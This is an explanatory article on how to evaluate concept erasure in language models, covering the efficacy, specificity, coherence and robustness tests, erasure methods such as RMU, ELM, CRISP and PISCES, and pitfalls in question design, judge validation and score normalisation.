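# How to evaluate concept erasure in language models: efficacy, specificity, coherence and robustness

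## What concept erasure is and where the four tests come from

Concept erasure is a lasting change to the weights of a language model that aims to remove the model's knowledge of one subject and leave the rest of the model intact. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well, and they hold what the model has learned. Because models train on huge collections of web text, they can reproduce unwelcome material such as copyrighted books, personal details or knowledge useful for building weapons. A company that offers a chatbot for children may also not want it to discuss guns.

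Researchers usually test concept erasure on Harry Potter. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of texts. They had replaced the names and terms peculiar to the books with generic ones in those texts. The resulting model is called "Who's Harry Potter". If such an erasure succeeds completely, the model can no longer answer questions about Harry's school or friends, but it can still answer questions about *The Lord of the Rings* and Prince Harry.

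Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, define the goal as a model that cannot generate correct information about the concept but keeps its other knowledge and abilities. They concede that "concept" is hard to define, and use it to mean a group of features, examples or words that people recognise as sharing a property and that researchers can locate inside the model, such as Harry Potter, Sunday or guns. Evaluators still have to choose what belongs to a concept. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found that the Who's Harry Potter model had also lost knowledge about the production of the films, and they counted this as damage to a neighbouring subject. Another evaluator could as reasonably count the films as part of the target.

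Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) add two conditions in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*. The change must be persistent, meaning that it is made in the model's weights and doesn't require an extra step each time someone uses the model. It must also be robust, so that further training or prompts designed to recover the knowledge don't bring it back. After erasure, the model should do no better than guessing on questions about the concept. To achieve this, they use a forget set of texts about the concept and a retain set of unrelated texts.

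### Neighbouring techniques

Developers usually keep a model from giving harmful answers by training it to refuse. The model still has the knowledge, though, and users can extract it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat refusal training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to remove the knowledge itself, so that the model would have nothing to reveal even after a successful jailbreak. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use the term behavioural suppression for blocking an output when the knowledge behind it may still be recoverable. They warn that refusal alone does not show that the knowledge has been removed.

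An output filter suppresses in the same sense. It is a separate program that checks the model's replies and withholds the forbidden ones. It doesn't change the weights, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the filter. Developers can also remove unwanted texts from the data before training, but most people who work with a finished model have no say in that, and later fine-tuning can reintroduce the material.

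Concept erasure is a kind of machine unlearning, which began with the narrower task of removing the influence of particular training examples, mostly for privacy. Let D be the training data, F the examples to delete and A the randomized training procedure. Unlearning is exact if the updated weights have the same probability distribution as A(D without F), the weights produced by training from scratch on the remaining data. This standard can't be applied to a concept like Harry Potter, because a model learns about it from the novels, reviews, fan sites, quizzes and news reports, and nobody has a complete list of these sources. As Xu and colleagues point out, a convenient forget set can leave out records that contributed. Without a complete list, nobody can retrain a model for comparison, so evaluators have to test the erased model by questioning it and judging its behaviour.

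Anyone who searches the literature for "concept erasure" will also meet an older use of the words. There the target is an attribute, such as gender, in a model's representations, the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes for a word or sentence as it works. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, set out to change these vectors so that no linear classifier, a program that predicts the attribute from weighted sums of a vector's entries, can beat a constant guess. They proved that this holds exactly when every class has the same average vector: for gender, when the vectors for male and female examples have the same mean. Their formula reaches that state with the smallest possible average squared change:

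r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the original vector and μ is the mean of all vectors. W rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, W⁺ reverses the rescaling, and P projects onto the directions that correlate with the attribute. In effect, the formula subtracts the part of x that a linear classifier could use to predict gender.

LEACE therefore comes with a proof, which no method for erasing Harry Potter has. But the proof covers only linear classifiers and a single label, whereas Harry Potter is a large body of facts. LEACE also changes the vectors that pass through the model, not the weights. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish their own work from this tradition on both counts. The older sense is still in use. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) defines concept erasure as suppressing information about a concept in a representation and uses LEACE as its main tool.

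### The methods and the general benchmarks

Eight methods recur in the evaluations, and they differ mainly in which part of the model they change. A language model first uses an embedding table to convert each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the intermediate vectors are called activations. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), where earlier studies located much of the model's factual knowledge.

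RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), from Li and colleagues, fine-tunes a few layers so that activations for the forget set move towards random vectors, while a penalty keeps activations for the retain set close to their original values. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduces ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which trains a small add-on to the weights. The modified model is trained to match the original model's predictions, reweighted so that text typical of an expert on the concept becomes less likely. It is also trained to reply fluently to prompts about the erased concept. CRISP (Tomer Ashuach and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. It selects features that respond strongly to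 the forget set but not to the retain set, and fine-tunes the model to suppress them.

MEMIT and AlphaEdit come from knowledge editing, a field that changes chosen facts in a model without retraining all of it. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which calculates changes to the MLP weights of several layers to update many facts at once. *AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a constraint that limits the edit to directions that should not disturb the facts to be kept. Such methods work on facts written as subject, relation and object. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that this is awkward for whole concepts, because erasing uranium would require listing every relation the model has learned about it.

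PISCES, their own method, needs no fine-tuning. It applies a sparse autoencoder to the MLP weights, finds the features whose most strongly associated words belong to the concept, sets those features to negative values and writes the rebuilt weights back into the model. SNMF (semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation) factors MLP activations into a set of shared directions and removes the concept's directions from the MLP weights. EMBER (EMBedding ERasure), the main proposal of Suslik and colleagues, edits the embedding table. It splits the token vectors into shared components and subtracts the Harry Potter components from the vectors of a few tokens related to the books. EMBER can run alone, but it is meant to supplement methods that edit the MLP layers.

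Researchers also often use four general benchmarks. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), also from Li and colleagues, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, computer security and chemistry; researchers use it as the material a model should forget. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. AlpacaEval is a set of everyday instructions, such as a request for three steps to stay healthy, and a second language model grades the replies. MT-Bench tests how well a model holds a conversation over several turns and follows instructions in it.

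### Where the four tests come from

Part of the vocabulary comes from knowledge editing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) evaluated ROME, a method that writes a single false fact into a model, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Efficacy was the share of cases in which the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and a paraphrase score repeated the check with other wordings. Specificity was the share of cases in which nearby subjects kept their correct answers. For example, the model should still identify other physicists as physicists after the edit to Curie. They also measured fluency with a statistic that falls when text becomes repetitive.

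Their results show why one score is not enough. On GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, plain fine-tuning scored 100% on efficacy but only 10.3% on specificity, because the edited model gave the new answer for neighbouring subjects too. ROME scored 99.9% on efficacy and 78.9% on specificity. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) referred to the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores as a convention. Erasure researchers later used high efficacy to mean that the model no longer gives the old answers, whereas in model editing it means that the model gives the new one.

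People who worked on unlearning had a simpler habit, which was to test forgetting and retention and stop there. Lynch and colleagues tabulated 17 earlier works. Only one had tested whether knowledge came back through fine-tuning, and only one had looked for side effects on similar subjects. They proposed eight further checks and ran them on the Who's Harry Potter model:

- prompts in Spanish and Russian
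- jailbreaks
- passages or summaries from the books in the prompt
- fine-tuning on excerpts from the books
- trivia questions
- a search for the answers in the model's activations
- a comparison with simply instructing a model to act as if it knew nothing of Harry Potter
- questions on related subjects

The model's creators had used a score they named Familiarity, for which GPT-4 graded the model's continuations of Harry Potter passages. By that measure, the model's knowledge had fallen by 77%, but the erased model did better than the original on short-answer trivia. Lynch and colleagues suspected that Familiarity overstated the method's success, because a high score requires terms specific to the books, and the method trains the model to avoid those terms.

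A month later, Li and colleagues measured something in each of the four categories, though they did not present the categories as a scheme. They measured forgetting with WMDP, retained knowledge with MMLU and fluency with MT-Bench, and they attacked the erased model with GCG, a program that searches for prompt wording likely to break a model's defences. They did not consider later fine-tuning as an attack, reasoning that a company serving a closed model can always erase last, after any fine-tuning.

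Gandikota and colleagues turned such measurements into explicit requirements in October 2024. The first version of their paper listed three: innocence, specificity and seamlessness. Innocence meant that the knowledge is gone however the question is asked, and that it is also gone from the activations. Specificity meant that the model performs as well as before on unrelated matters. Seamlessness meant that the model writes fluent text even when the prompt concerns the erased concept. This last requirement addressed a fault they saw in RMU, whose models responded to such prompts with obvious gibberish. In the first version they also ran GCG attacks as an extra measurement, and a later version made robustness a separate criterion.

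In the same month, Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed a more demanding test of robustness in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrained the erased model on some of the removed facts to see whether other, independent facts returned. In 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the earlier tests under the names efficacy, specificity, coherence and robustness, crediting both Lynch and colleagues and Deeb and Roger. They tested robustness by retraining and left out attack prompts, which had had a negligible effect in their preliminary trials. Suslik and colleagues kept all four headings in 2026.

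The four tests are a research convention that comes mostly from a few related papers. Clara Suslik and Mor Geva co-wrote both the PISCES and EMBER papers, and David Bau worked on both ROME and ELM. No standards body has set the tests, and other researchers use different criteria. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, cite an earlier list of effectiveness, preserved utility and efficiency, the last of which the four tests don't cover. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses only WMDP and MMLU accuracy for its experiment on hazardous knowledge. Xu and colleagues use six criteria: efficacy, specificity, utility, robustness, persistence (whether the removal outlasts later updates and interactions) and completeness (whether the tests cover every place where the information could survive).

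In ordinary words, the four tests ask:

- Efficacy: can the model still answer questions about Harry Potter?
- Specificity: does it still know everything else, including *The Lord of the Rings*?
- Coherence: does it still follow instructions and write sensible text?
- Robustness: does the knowledge stay away when someone trains the model again?

A hypothetical model answers 40 of 50 questions about Harry Potter before erasure and 3 after it. Its scores on *The Lord of the Rings* and on MMLU are unchanged, and it replies clearly to everyday requests. A tester then takes a set of articles about Harry Potter, removes every passage that answers one of the 50 questions, and briefly fine-tunes the model on the rest. The model now answers 37 of the questions. It passes the tests for efficacy, specificity and coherence but fails the test for robustness.

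## Preparing the questions, the judge and the baseline

Before erasing anything, an evaluator has to decide what belongs to the concept, write questions about it, hold some out for the final test, check the judge that will grade the answers, and measure the original model. The same erased model can look much better or worse depending on how carefully the evaluator prepares.

### Fixing the boundary

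The evaluator first lists what the model should lose and what it should keep. For Harry Potter, this means deciding on cases such as the production of the films, which Lynch and colleagues wanted the model to keep. The list of what to keep usually covers neighbouring subjects, general knowledge and everyday instructions. Suslik and colleagues, for example, expect a model to know that rabies spreads through the bites of infected animals after COVID-19 is erased, and to know the capital of France after the Republic of Ireland is erased.

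Some concepts have no clear boundary. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues used PISCES to erase uranium from Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open model from Google, they found seven features to remove. None matched uranium specifically, and some represented nuclear topics in general. The model kept 37% of its original accuracy on uranium questions, compared with 4% on golf questions when they erased golf, whose features did match. To judge an erasure like the uranium one, the evaluator must already have decided whether reactors and atomic weapons belong to the target. Deciding after seeing the scores would let the evaluator count any damage to nuclear physics as success.

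The same fact can also end up on both the list of knowledge to erase and the list of knowledge to keep. One question about the Republic of Ireland asks for the country's best-selling rock band, which is U2. If a test of whether the model still knows about rock music asks for the same fact, the model can't pass both tests.

### Writing the questions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write 100 questions with answers for each concept, using the concept's Wikipedia entry and the model's general knowledge. Their prompt called for easy questions, which suit a test of forgetting because the original model must be able to answer them. The questions also couldn't repeat each other, stray from the concept or depend on current events. Each needed exactly one correct answer, which ruled out wordings like "Name one X". They used a second prompt to generate 100 questions on similar subjects, such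 as *The Lord of the Rings* or Marvel for Harry Potter.

The researchers then checked a random 5% of the answers by hand and found them all accurate. With 200 questions for each of 11 concepts, that is about 110 answers. At 95% confidence, the error rate across the full set could still be as high as 2.7%, or about five wrong answers per concept.

A question may also have more than one accurate answer. One question is which online file-sharing method spread large amounts of pirated pornography in the 2000s. The answer key lists BitTorrent, but a reader could defend other networks of the period. An evaluator testing a single concept has only 200 questions and can read them all.

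Suslik and colleagues reused these questions and had a Gemini model write new sets for seven more concepts. The same model added three plausible wrong answers to every question, so that each could also be asked as a four-option multiple-choice question. The team shuffled the options to vary the position of the correct answer.

The wrong options need checking too. One question asks for Harry Potter's middle name and offers James, John, Sirius and Lily. A model with no knowledge of Harry Potter can rule out Lily because it is a girl's name, and then has a one-in-three chance. Another asks which subgenus SARS-CoV-2 belongs to, and only the correct option, Sarbecovirus, starts with the same three letters as SARS. Questions like these raise the true chance level above the 25% that the scoring formula subtracts. One way to find them is to give the test to someone who doesn't know the subject.

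Both groups also used Wikipedia pages about the concept as the forget set and as source material for the questions. The questions are therefore more likely to cover facts that the erasure method worked on directly. The model may have learned other facts about Harry Potter from the novels or fan sites, and a low score on these questions is weaker evidence that it has lost those facts. An evaluator can add questions from a source outside the forget set.

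### Splitting the questions

Every erasure method has settings to choose, such as how strongly to edit and in which layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried 100 combinations for each method, concept and model, and Suslik and colleagues tried 144 for each method that edits the MLP layers. Both chose the best combination on one set of questions and reported results on another. Suslik and colleagues randomly split each concept's 100 questions into 50 for choosing settings (the validation set) and 50 for the final test, and ran the chosen combination on the test questions once. They also split the general benchmarks, using 50 validation and 1,000 test questions from MMLU, and 150 validation and 150 test prompts from AlpacaEval.

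Unless the questions are split into one set for choosing a combination and another for reporting its score, the reported score will partly reflect luck. Suppose all 144 combinations leave the model able to answer 40% of questions of this kind. On any particular 50 questions, some combinations will score above 40% and others below. If their luck were independent, the lowest of the 144 scores would be around 22%. An evaluator who picked that combination and reported its score on the same 50 questions would claim an erasure almost twice as deep as the real one, because on fresh questions the score would return to about 40%. In practice the combinations resemble each other and are tested on the same questions, so the error is smaller, but it always makes the method look better than it is.

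Even with the split, a fair comparison requires trying a similar number of combinations for each method, because a method that gets 144 tries has a better chance of finding a good combination than one that gets ten.

The format of the validation questions also matters. Suslik and colleagues chose settings for CRISP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a subset of eight concepts. The erased model scored 38.3% on the multiple-choice test when they chose the settings with multiple-choice questions, and 61.0% when they used open-ended questions.

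Splitting the questions also doesn't separate the concepts used for tuning from those used for testing. Suslik and colleagues chose several of their method's internal thresholds using results for 11 concepts on Gemma, and those 11 are among the 18 in their final averages. Only the other seven show how the thresholds work on concepts that weren't used to choose them.

The test questions should be final before anyone prepares the text for the retraining test, because that text has to leave out their answers.

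### Validating the judge

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with the key. Open-ended answers are harder to mark because the model may write up to 200 tokens of free text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and had it judge whether the reply was right.

Many replies are easy to grade. Draco Malfoy's father is called Lucius, but when asked for his first name, one erased model answered "Lionel" and another rambled about riddles. Other replies require judgement. A model edited with MEMIT answered the question about file-sharing by saying that the method was "likely related to the BitTorrent protocol". Graders might disagree about whether to accept that answer.

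To check their judge, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a procedure that Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed to show whether a language model can replace a human annotator, meaning a person who labels data. It needs a sample of answers that several people have graded, and it works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each answer, compare the judge's grade and that annotator's grade with the grades of the remaining annotators. Whichever agrees with more of them wins, and equal agreement is a tie.
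3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Use a statistical test to check that the judge's figure is higher than the annotator's figure minus a tolerance, written ε. The tolerance gives the judge some credit for being cheaper.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the judge succeeds, and it passes at 0.5 or more.

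With three annotators and right-or-wrong grades, the judge and the annotator it is compared with tie on most answers. They always tie when the other two annotators disagree, because any grade then matches exactly one of those two. One can beat the other only when the other two annotators agree and the judge and the third annotator give different grades.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues had three graduate students grade 120 answers drawn evenly across concepts, methods, models and question sets. The judge passed with a winning rate of 0.67 (p = 0.027) at a tolerance of 0.1.

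The winning rate of 0.67 means that the judge succeeded against two of the three student annotators, not that it agreed with people 67% of the time. With three annotators, the rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The p-value is harder to interpret, because the procedure gives one for each annotator and Gur-Arieh and colleagues report only one. Under the correction that Calderon and colleagues recommend, a winning rate of 2/3 requires two p-values of about 0.018 or less. The reported 0.027 exceeds that threshold, so it is presumably a corrected or combined figure, unless Gur-Arieh and colleagues skipped the correction.

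The design was otherwise reasonable. Calderon and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled ones and 0.1 for crowd workers, so 0.1 is the strictest. They found that a judge usually needs 100 to 150 graded items to pass at that level. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report how well their annotators agreed, which Calderon and colleagues advise doing because inconsistent annotators are easier to match.

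The result supports using this judge for the overall averages, but it is much weaker evidence that the judge scores any single method accurately. With 11 concepts, five methods and two models, there were 110 combinations, and the students saw about one answer from each. If the judge were too generous to one method's rambling replies, that would distort the comparison between methods, and a sample this small would be unlikely to reveal it. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing a judge separately in each domain it is used in.

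Skewed grades can also let a useless judge pass validation. Suppose an evaluator validates a judge only on answers from well-erased models, and 6 of the 120 answers are correct. If the annotators all agree, a judge that marks every answer as incorrect would lose to each annotator on those six and tie on the other 114. The 5% difference is within the 10% tolerance, and the statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.007 against each annotator, so the judge would pass with a winning rate of 1.

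Calderon and colleagues saw something close to this in their experiments. Annotators had given 89% of a set of summaries the top score for consistency, and a weak model passed the test for consistency because it gave the top score about as often. They propose a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. Including answers from the original model also helps, because many of them will be right. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' sample was probably less skewed because it also drew on their similar-domain questions, on which erased models did much better.

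*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer procedure that doesn't require the same people to grade every answer. It repeatedly draws panels of three human grades per item, replaces one with the judge's grade and measures how much the agreement within the panels changes. The judge passes if the data rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. In simulations, the test accepted 88% of judges that were better than the human annotators with 100 items, and 98% with 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of those that were worse. Right-or-wrong grades need more items than labels with several categories.

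Omar and colleagues also tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. Even with the best prompt for each, the models passed in only 95 of 201 cases, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a new judge will pass. The result for Gemini 2.0 Flash doesn't apply to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Suslik and colleagues used. That result also covers only judgments of correctness, but both groups had judges grade fluency and instruction-following too.

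Comparing the judge with people can't detect mistakes that both make. The students saw the same answer key as the judge, so if the key was wrong, the students and the judge would probably have made the same error.

### Measuring the baseline and normalising

The last step is to run the original model on all the questions, with the same prompts, length limit and judge that the erased model will face. Its score is the baseline. Averaged over 18 concepts, Suslik and colleagues measured these baselines on the questions about the concepts:

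| Model | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 73.3% | 52.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.4% | 67.1% |

An erased model that scores 20% has lost more if it started at 84% than if it started at 52%. To make scores comparable, Suslik and colleagues express each one as a share of the baseline. For open-ended questions, where a random guess is almost never right, they use a simple ratio:

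share kept = erased accuracy / baseline accuracy

For multiple-choice questions with four options, they first subtract the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

share kept = (erased accuracy − 0.25) / (baseline accuracy − 0.25)

The second formula gives the chance-corrected accuracy. Both results are limited to between 0 and 1, where 1 means the model does as well as before erasure and 0 means it does no better than chance.

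The correction makes a large difference. After CRISP erased the concepts from Llama, the model scored 36.9% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with the baseline of 84.4%. The simple ratio is 36.9 / 84.4, or 44%, which makes the erasure look only about half complete. The corrected ratio is (36.9 − 25) / (84.4 − 25), or 20%. These figures use scores averaged over all the concepts; calculating the ratio for each concept and then averaging can give a slightly different number.

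The corrected figure is the better estimate of how much knowledge the model retains. Suppose a model can recall a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then k + 0.25(1 − k), which equals 0.25 + 0.75k. On this assumption, Llama could recall about 79% of the answers before erasure and 16% after it, so it retained about 20% of its original knowledge. A model that retained nothing would score 25%, and the simple ratio would still put its retained knowledge at 30%.

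The assumption is rough, because a model may know enough to rule out two options without knowing the answer. In that case, and when wrong options are weak, like Lily, the formula overstates how many answers the model knows.

Limiting the result to between 0 and 1 hides scores below chance. After RMU, Llama scored 22.8%, for which the formula gives −4%, and the limit turns this into 0. A gap that small is probably luck, but a score of 5% could mean that the model still recognises the right option and avoids it, since random guessing is right about a quarter of the time. Someone could then recover much of the knowledge by noting which option the model avoids, yet the limited score would indicate perfect erasure. A very low score can also mean that the model is too damaged to choose an option. Publishing the raw accuracy next to the normalised score, as Suslik and colleagues do, lets readers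 notice both problems.

The limit also distorts averages. For example, a model that guesses on two concepts, each with a baseline of 85%, might score 15% on one and 35% on the other. Without the limit, the results are −17% and +17%, which correctly average to zero. With the limit, they become 0 and 17%, and the average is 8%, as if the model had kept that share of its knowledge. It is safer to average first and apply the limit afterwards, if at all.

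At the other end, the limit hides improvements over the baseline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't apply one, and they report that Gemma scored 101.2% of its baseline on MMLU after they erased its knowledge of Greek culture.

Normalising doesn't make up for questions that the original model couldn't answer. If the model gets a question wrong both before and after erasure, we can't tell whether the erasure worked. Gemma's open-ended baseline is 52.3%, so only about 26 of the 50 test questions for a typical concept can show any forgetting. Dividing by the baseline puts the score on the right scale, but the score is less certain because it still depends on those 26 questions. The problem is worse when the multiple-choice baseline is close to chance. With a baseline of 35%, one question out of 50 changes the share kept by 20 percentage points.

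An evaluator can drop the questions that the original model gets wrong, but should first ask every question several times, shuffling the options each time. By the same arithmetic as before, Gemma's multiple-choice score of 73.3% includes about 64% from knowledge and 9% from lucky guesses. If the evaluator keeps the questions answered by luck, erasure will seem to remove knowledge that the original model never had.

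## Testing whether the knowledge is gone (efficacy)

To test efficacy, the evaluator asks the erased model the held-out questions about the concept and compares its accuracy with the baseline. The same model can seem to have lost nearly all of its knowledge of the concept or only a little, depending on whether the questions are multiple-choice or require a written answer.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

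Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognize the correct answer among wrong ones, while open-ended questions test whether it can produce the answer unaided. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues introduced PISCES, they measured efficacy only with open-ended questions, which suited their focus on what the model can generate. By this measure, PISCES did slightly better than the four methods they compared it with, leaving Gemma with 14.3% of its baseline accuracy and Llama with 7.7%.

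Suslik and colleagues later tested PISCES in both formats on eight of the same concepts. On Gemma, open-ended accuracy fell from 62.0% to 6.5%, but multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 74.2% to 60.5%. After correction for guessing, the model kept about 10% of its knowledge by the open-ended test and about 72% by the multiple-choice test. They had used multiple-choice questions to choose the settings for PISCES, so tuning for open-ended questions doesn't explain the gap. They left PISCES out of their main comparison because it is meant to suppress open-ended output.

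The gap may arise because PISCES targets features tied to the concept's words. The model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing any of those words, because it only has to give a letter. When Suslik and colleagues added EMBER, which edits the vectors of the concept's tokens, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 60.5% to 37.0%. The model had probably been using those vectors to recognise the answers.

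Suslik and colleagues call multiple choice the more challenging format for an erasure method because accuracy stays higher there. Some of that difference comes from guessing, which alone gives 25% accuracy. The table below uses their average scores for the eight concepts, corrected for guessing, to show the share of the baseline that the model kept.

| Method | Gemma, multiple-choice | Gemma, open-ended | Llama, multiple-choice | Llama, open-ended |
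|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 72% | 10% | 43% | 7% |
| RMU | 37% | 13% | 0% | 6% |
| CRISP | 8% | 4% | 22% | 7% |
| EMBER | 41% | 40% | 42% | 59% |
| RMU with EMBER | 0% | 19% | −6% | 12% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 5% | 19% | 5% | 13% |

Neither multiple choice nor written answers are always the stricter test. Multiple choice is clearly stricter for PISCES, but written answers are stricter for RMU and CRISP when either is combined with EMBER. For example, Gemma edited with RMU and EMBER does no better than chance on multiple choice, but it can still write about a fifth of the answers it knew before.

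A near-zero score on open-ended questions supports only the claim that people who ask plain questions like these will rarely get a correct answer. That may be enough for the operator of a children's chatbot. It doesn't show that the knowledge has left the weights, and someone who can list a few candidate answers could still have the model choose between them. A chance-level score on multiple choice shows that the model doesn't pick out the correct answer even when it is among the options. The evaluator still has to check that the model isn't broken and that it can't write the answers when asked open-ended questions.

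Wrong answers can have many causes, but a run of correct answers in either format is evidence of knowledge, so the higher of the two shares is the safer estimate of what the model has kept. The higher of two noisy figures tends to be a little too high, so it is better to compare averages over many concepts than scores for one.

Earlier erased models also appeared to have lost more knowledge than they had. Gandikota and colleagues expanded the two-option Harry Potter questions of Lynch and colleagues to four options and gave them to the Who's Harry Potter model. It scored 58.6%, compared with 66.4% for the original model, so it kept about 81% of its knowledge after correction for guessing. The loss measured by the Familiarity score had been 77%. A model erased with ELM scored 38.3%, which means it kept about a third of its knowledge after the same correction.

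### The format used for tuning

The format of the validation questions matters for several methods, not just CRISP. Suslik and colleagues ran their search twice on the eight concepts, once with multiple-choice validation questions and once with open-ended ones. They tested every chosen model in both formats. The table gives Gemma's accuracy on questions about the erased concepts.

| Method | Multiple-choice test, tuned on multiple choice | Multiple-choice test, tuned on open-ended | Open-ended test, tuned on multiple choice | Open-ended test, tuned on open-ended |
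|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP | 28.7% | 58.5% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| SNMF | 45.2% | 57.2% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| PISCES | 60.5% | 66.8% | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| RMU | 43.2% | 41.5% | 8.2% | 5.8% |

Settings chosen with open-ended questions transfer badly to multiple-choice tests. By the multiple-choice test, CRISP leaves Gemma with about 68% of its knowledge when tuned on open-ended questions, compared with 8% when tuned on multiple choice. On Llama, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended tuning raises multiple-choice accuracy from 38.2% to 65.3% for SNMF and from 51.5% to 76.0% for PISCES. Settings chosen with multiple-choice questions keep open-ended accuracy low, and for CRISP and PISCES they do better on the open-ended test than settings chosen for it.

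That last result follows from how the search chooses an edit, which is by favoring a low score on the concept and high scores on everything else. A mild edit is enough to stop a model writing correct answers, so a search that uses open-ended questions can select one. Lowering multiple-choice scores takes a harsher edit, which also damages written answers.

Tuning CRISP on multiple choice also harms open-ended answers on similar subjects. Before erasure, Gemma answered 80.8% of these questions. After CRISP, it answered 51.8% with the settings tuned on open-ended questions and 33.5% with those tuned on multiple choice. Multiple-choice tuning transfers well to open-ended questions about the erased concepts, but the 2.5% score there is partly due to the model getting worse at open-ended questions in the whole area.

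RMU's results barely change with the tuning format (43.2% and 41.5% on Gemma, 25.2% and 24.2% on Llama). The method pushes activations towards random vectors, which probably disrupts the model's output whether it answers with a letter or a sentence.

Tuning an erasure method on multiple-choice questions is safer than tuning it on open-ended ones, provided that the final test uses both formats. If a method was tuned on open-ended questions, its multiple-choice score may reflect the tuning more than the method itself.

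### Why another study trusts multiple choice less

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, first released October 2025, to be presented at a conference in February 2027) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It finds that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning has worked.

Of the twelve methods used to remove biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, five push the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model. NPO (negative preference optimization), for example, treats the forget texts as answers to avoid. Four disturb the activations, as RMU does, and three, including ELM, train the model towards refusals or uninformed answers.

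Fan and colleagues then tested each model on WMDP by recording which option it chose and by having it write a reply. They graded the replies with an entailment score, which is the share of replies that a separate language model judges to imply the correct answer. The prompt included two worked examples of the expected answer format so that the tested model wouldn't lose marks for layout alone.

The original model's entailment score was 0.70. It fell to 0.02 after NPO, 0.16 after RMU and 0.38 after ELM. The order of the methods was much the same with two other graders, a larger entailment model and GPT-4o-mini. On multiple choice, however, NPO and RMU scored almost the same, at 28% and 27%.

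In one example from the study, NPO and RMU both made the model switch from the correct option to the same wrong one. When asked for a written reply, the NPO model repeated a meaningless fragment, and the RMU model produced a sentence unrelated to the question. Fan and colleagues then looked at the logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token. NPO had pushed the scores of all four answer letters down to similar low values, so none stood out clearly. RMU had kept the scores closer to the original model's but changed their order.

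The two groups criticise test formats for different reasons. Suslik and colleagues found models that couldn't write an answer but could still choose it, which makes open-ended questions too lenient. Fan and colleagues found models that failed to choose the answer, but the letter chosen didn't show why. One model had stopped producing usable text, and others could still write some correct answers. None of the twelve methods in their study edits the features behind particular output words, as PISCES does, so the study was unlikely to find the failure seen with PISCES. The results for RMU and CRISP with EMBER agree with Fan and colleagues' warning, because the ability to write answers survived better than the ability to choose them.

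But their evidence that RMU leaves knowledge behind is weaker than it looks. In the published example, the original model's open-ended reply starts with the letter of the correct option, which suggests the four options were still in the prompt. If they were, a model with no knowledge of the subject could copy out a random option and be right a quarter of the time, so RMU's 0.16 would not be a sign of knowledge, although ELM's 0.38 still would be. Evaluators who turn multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones should remove the options and rewrite any question that no longer makes sense without them.

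### Asking for the same fact in other ways

Questions can take many forms besides multiple-choice and open-ended. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested whether forgetting carries over from the form used in training to others. They used facts about 200 famous people and measured the probability that the model gives the correct answer, which is more sensitive than marking answers right or wrong.

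Rejection tuning, one of the methods tested, trains the model to answer questions by saying it doesn't know. It lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58% on plain questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 5% on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the texts it should forget badly, lowered that probability by 49% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 20% on multiple-choice questions.

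Their explanation is that these methods act on tokens. Training can make "1947" unlikely when the text is about Stephen King, but it doesn't make the letter A unlikely, so the model can still choose A when it stands for 1947. The same explanation fits PISCES.

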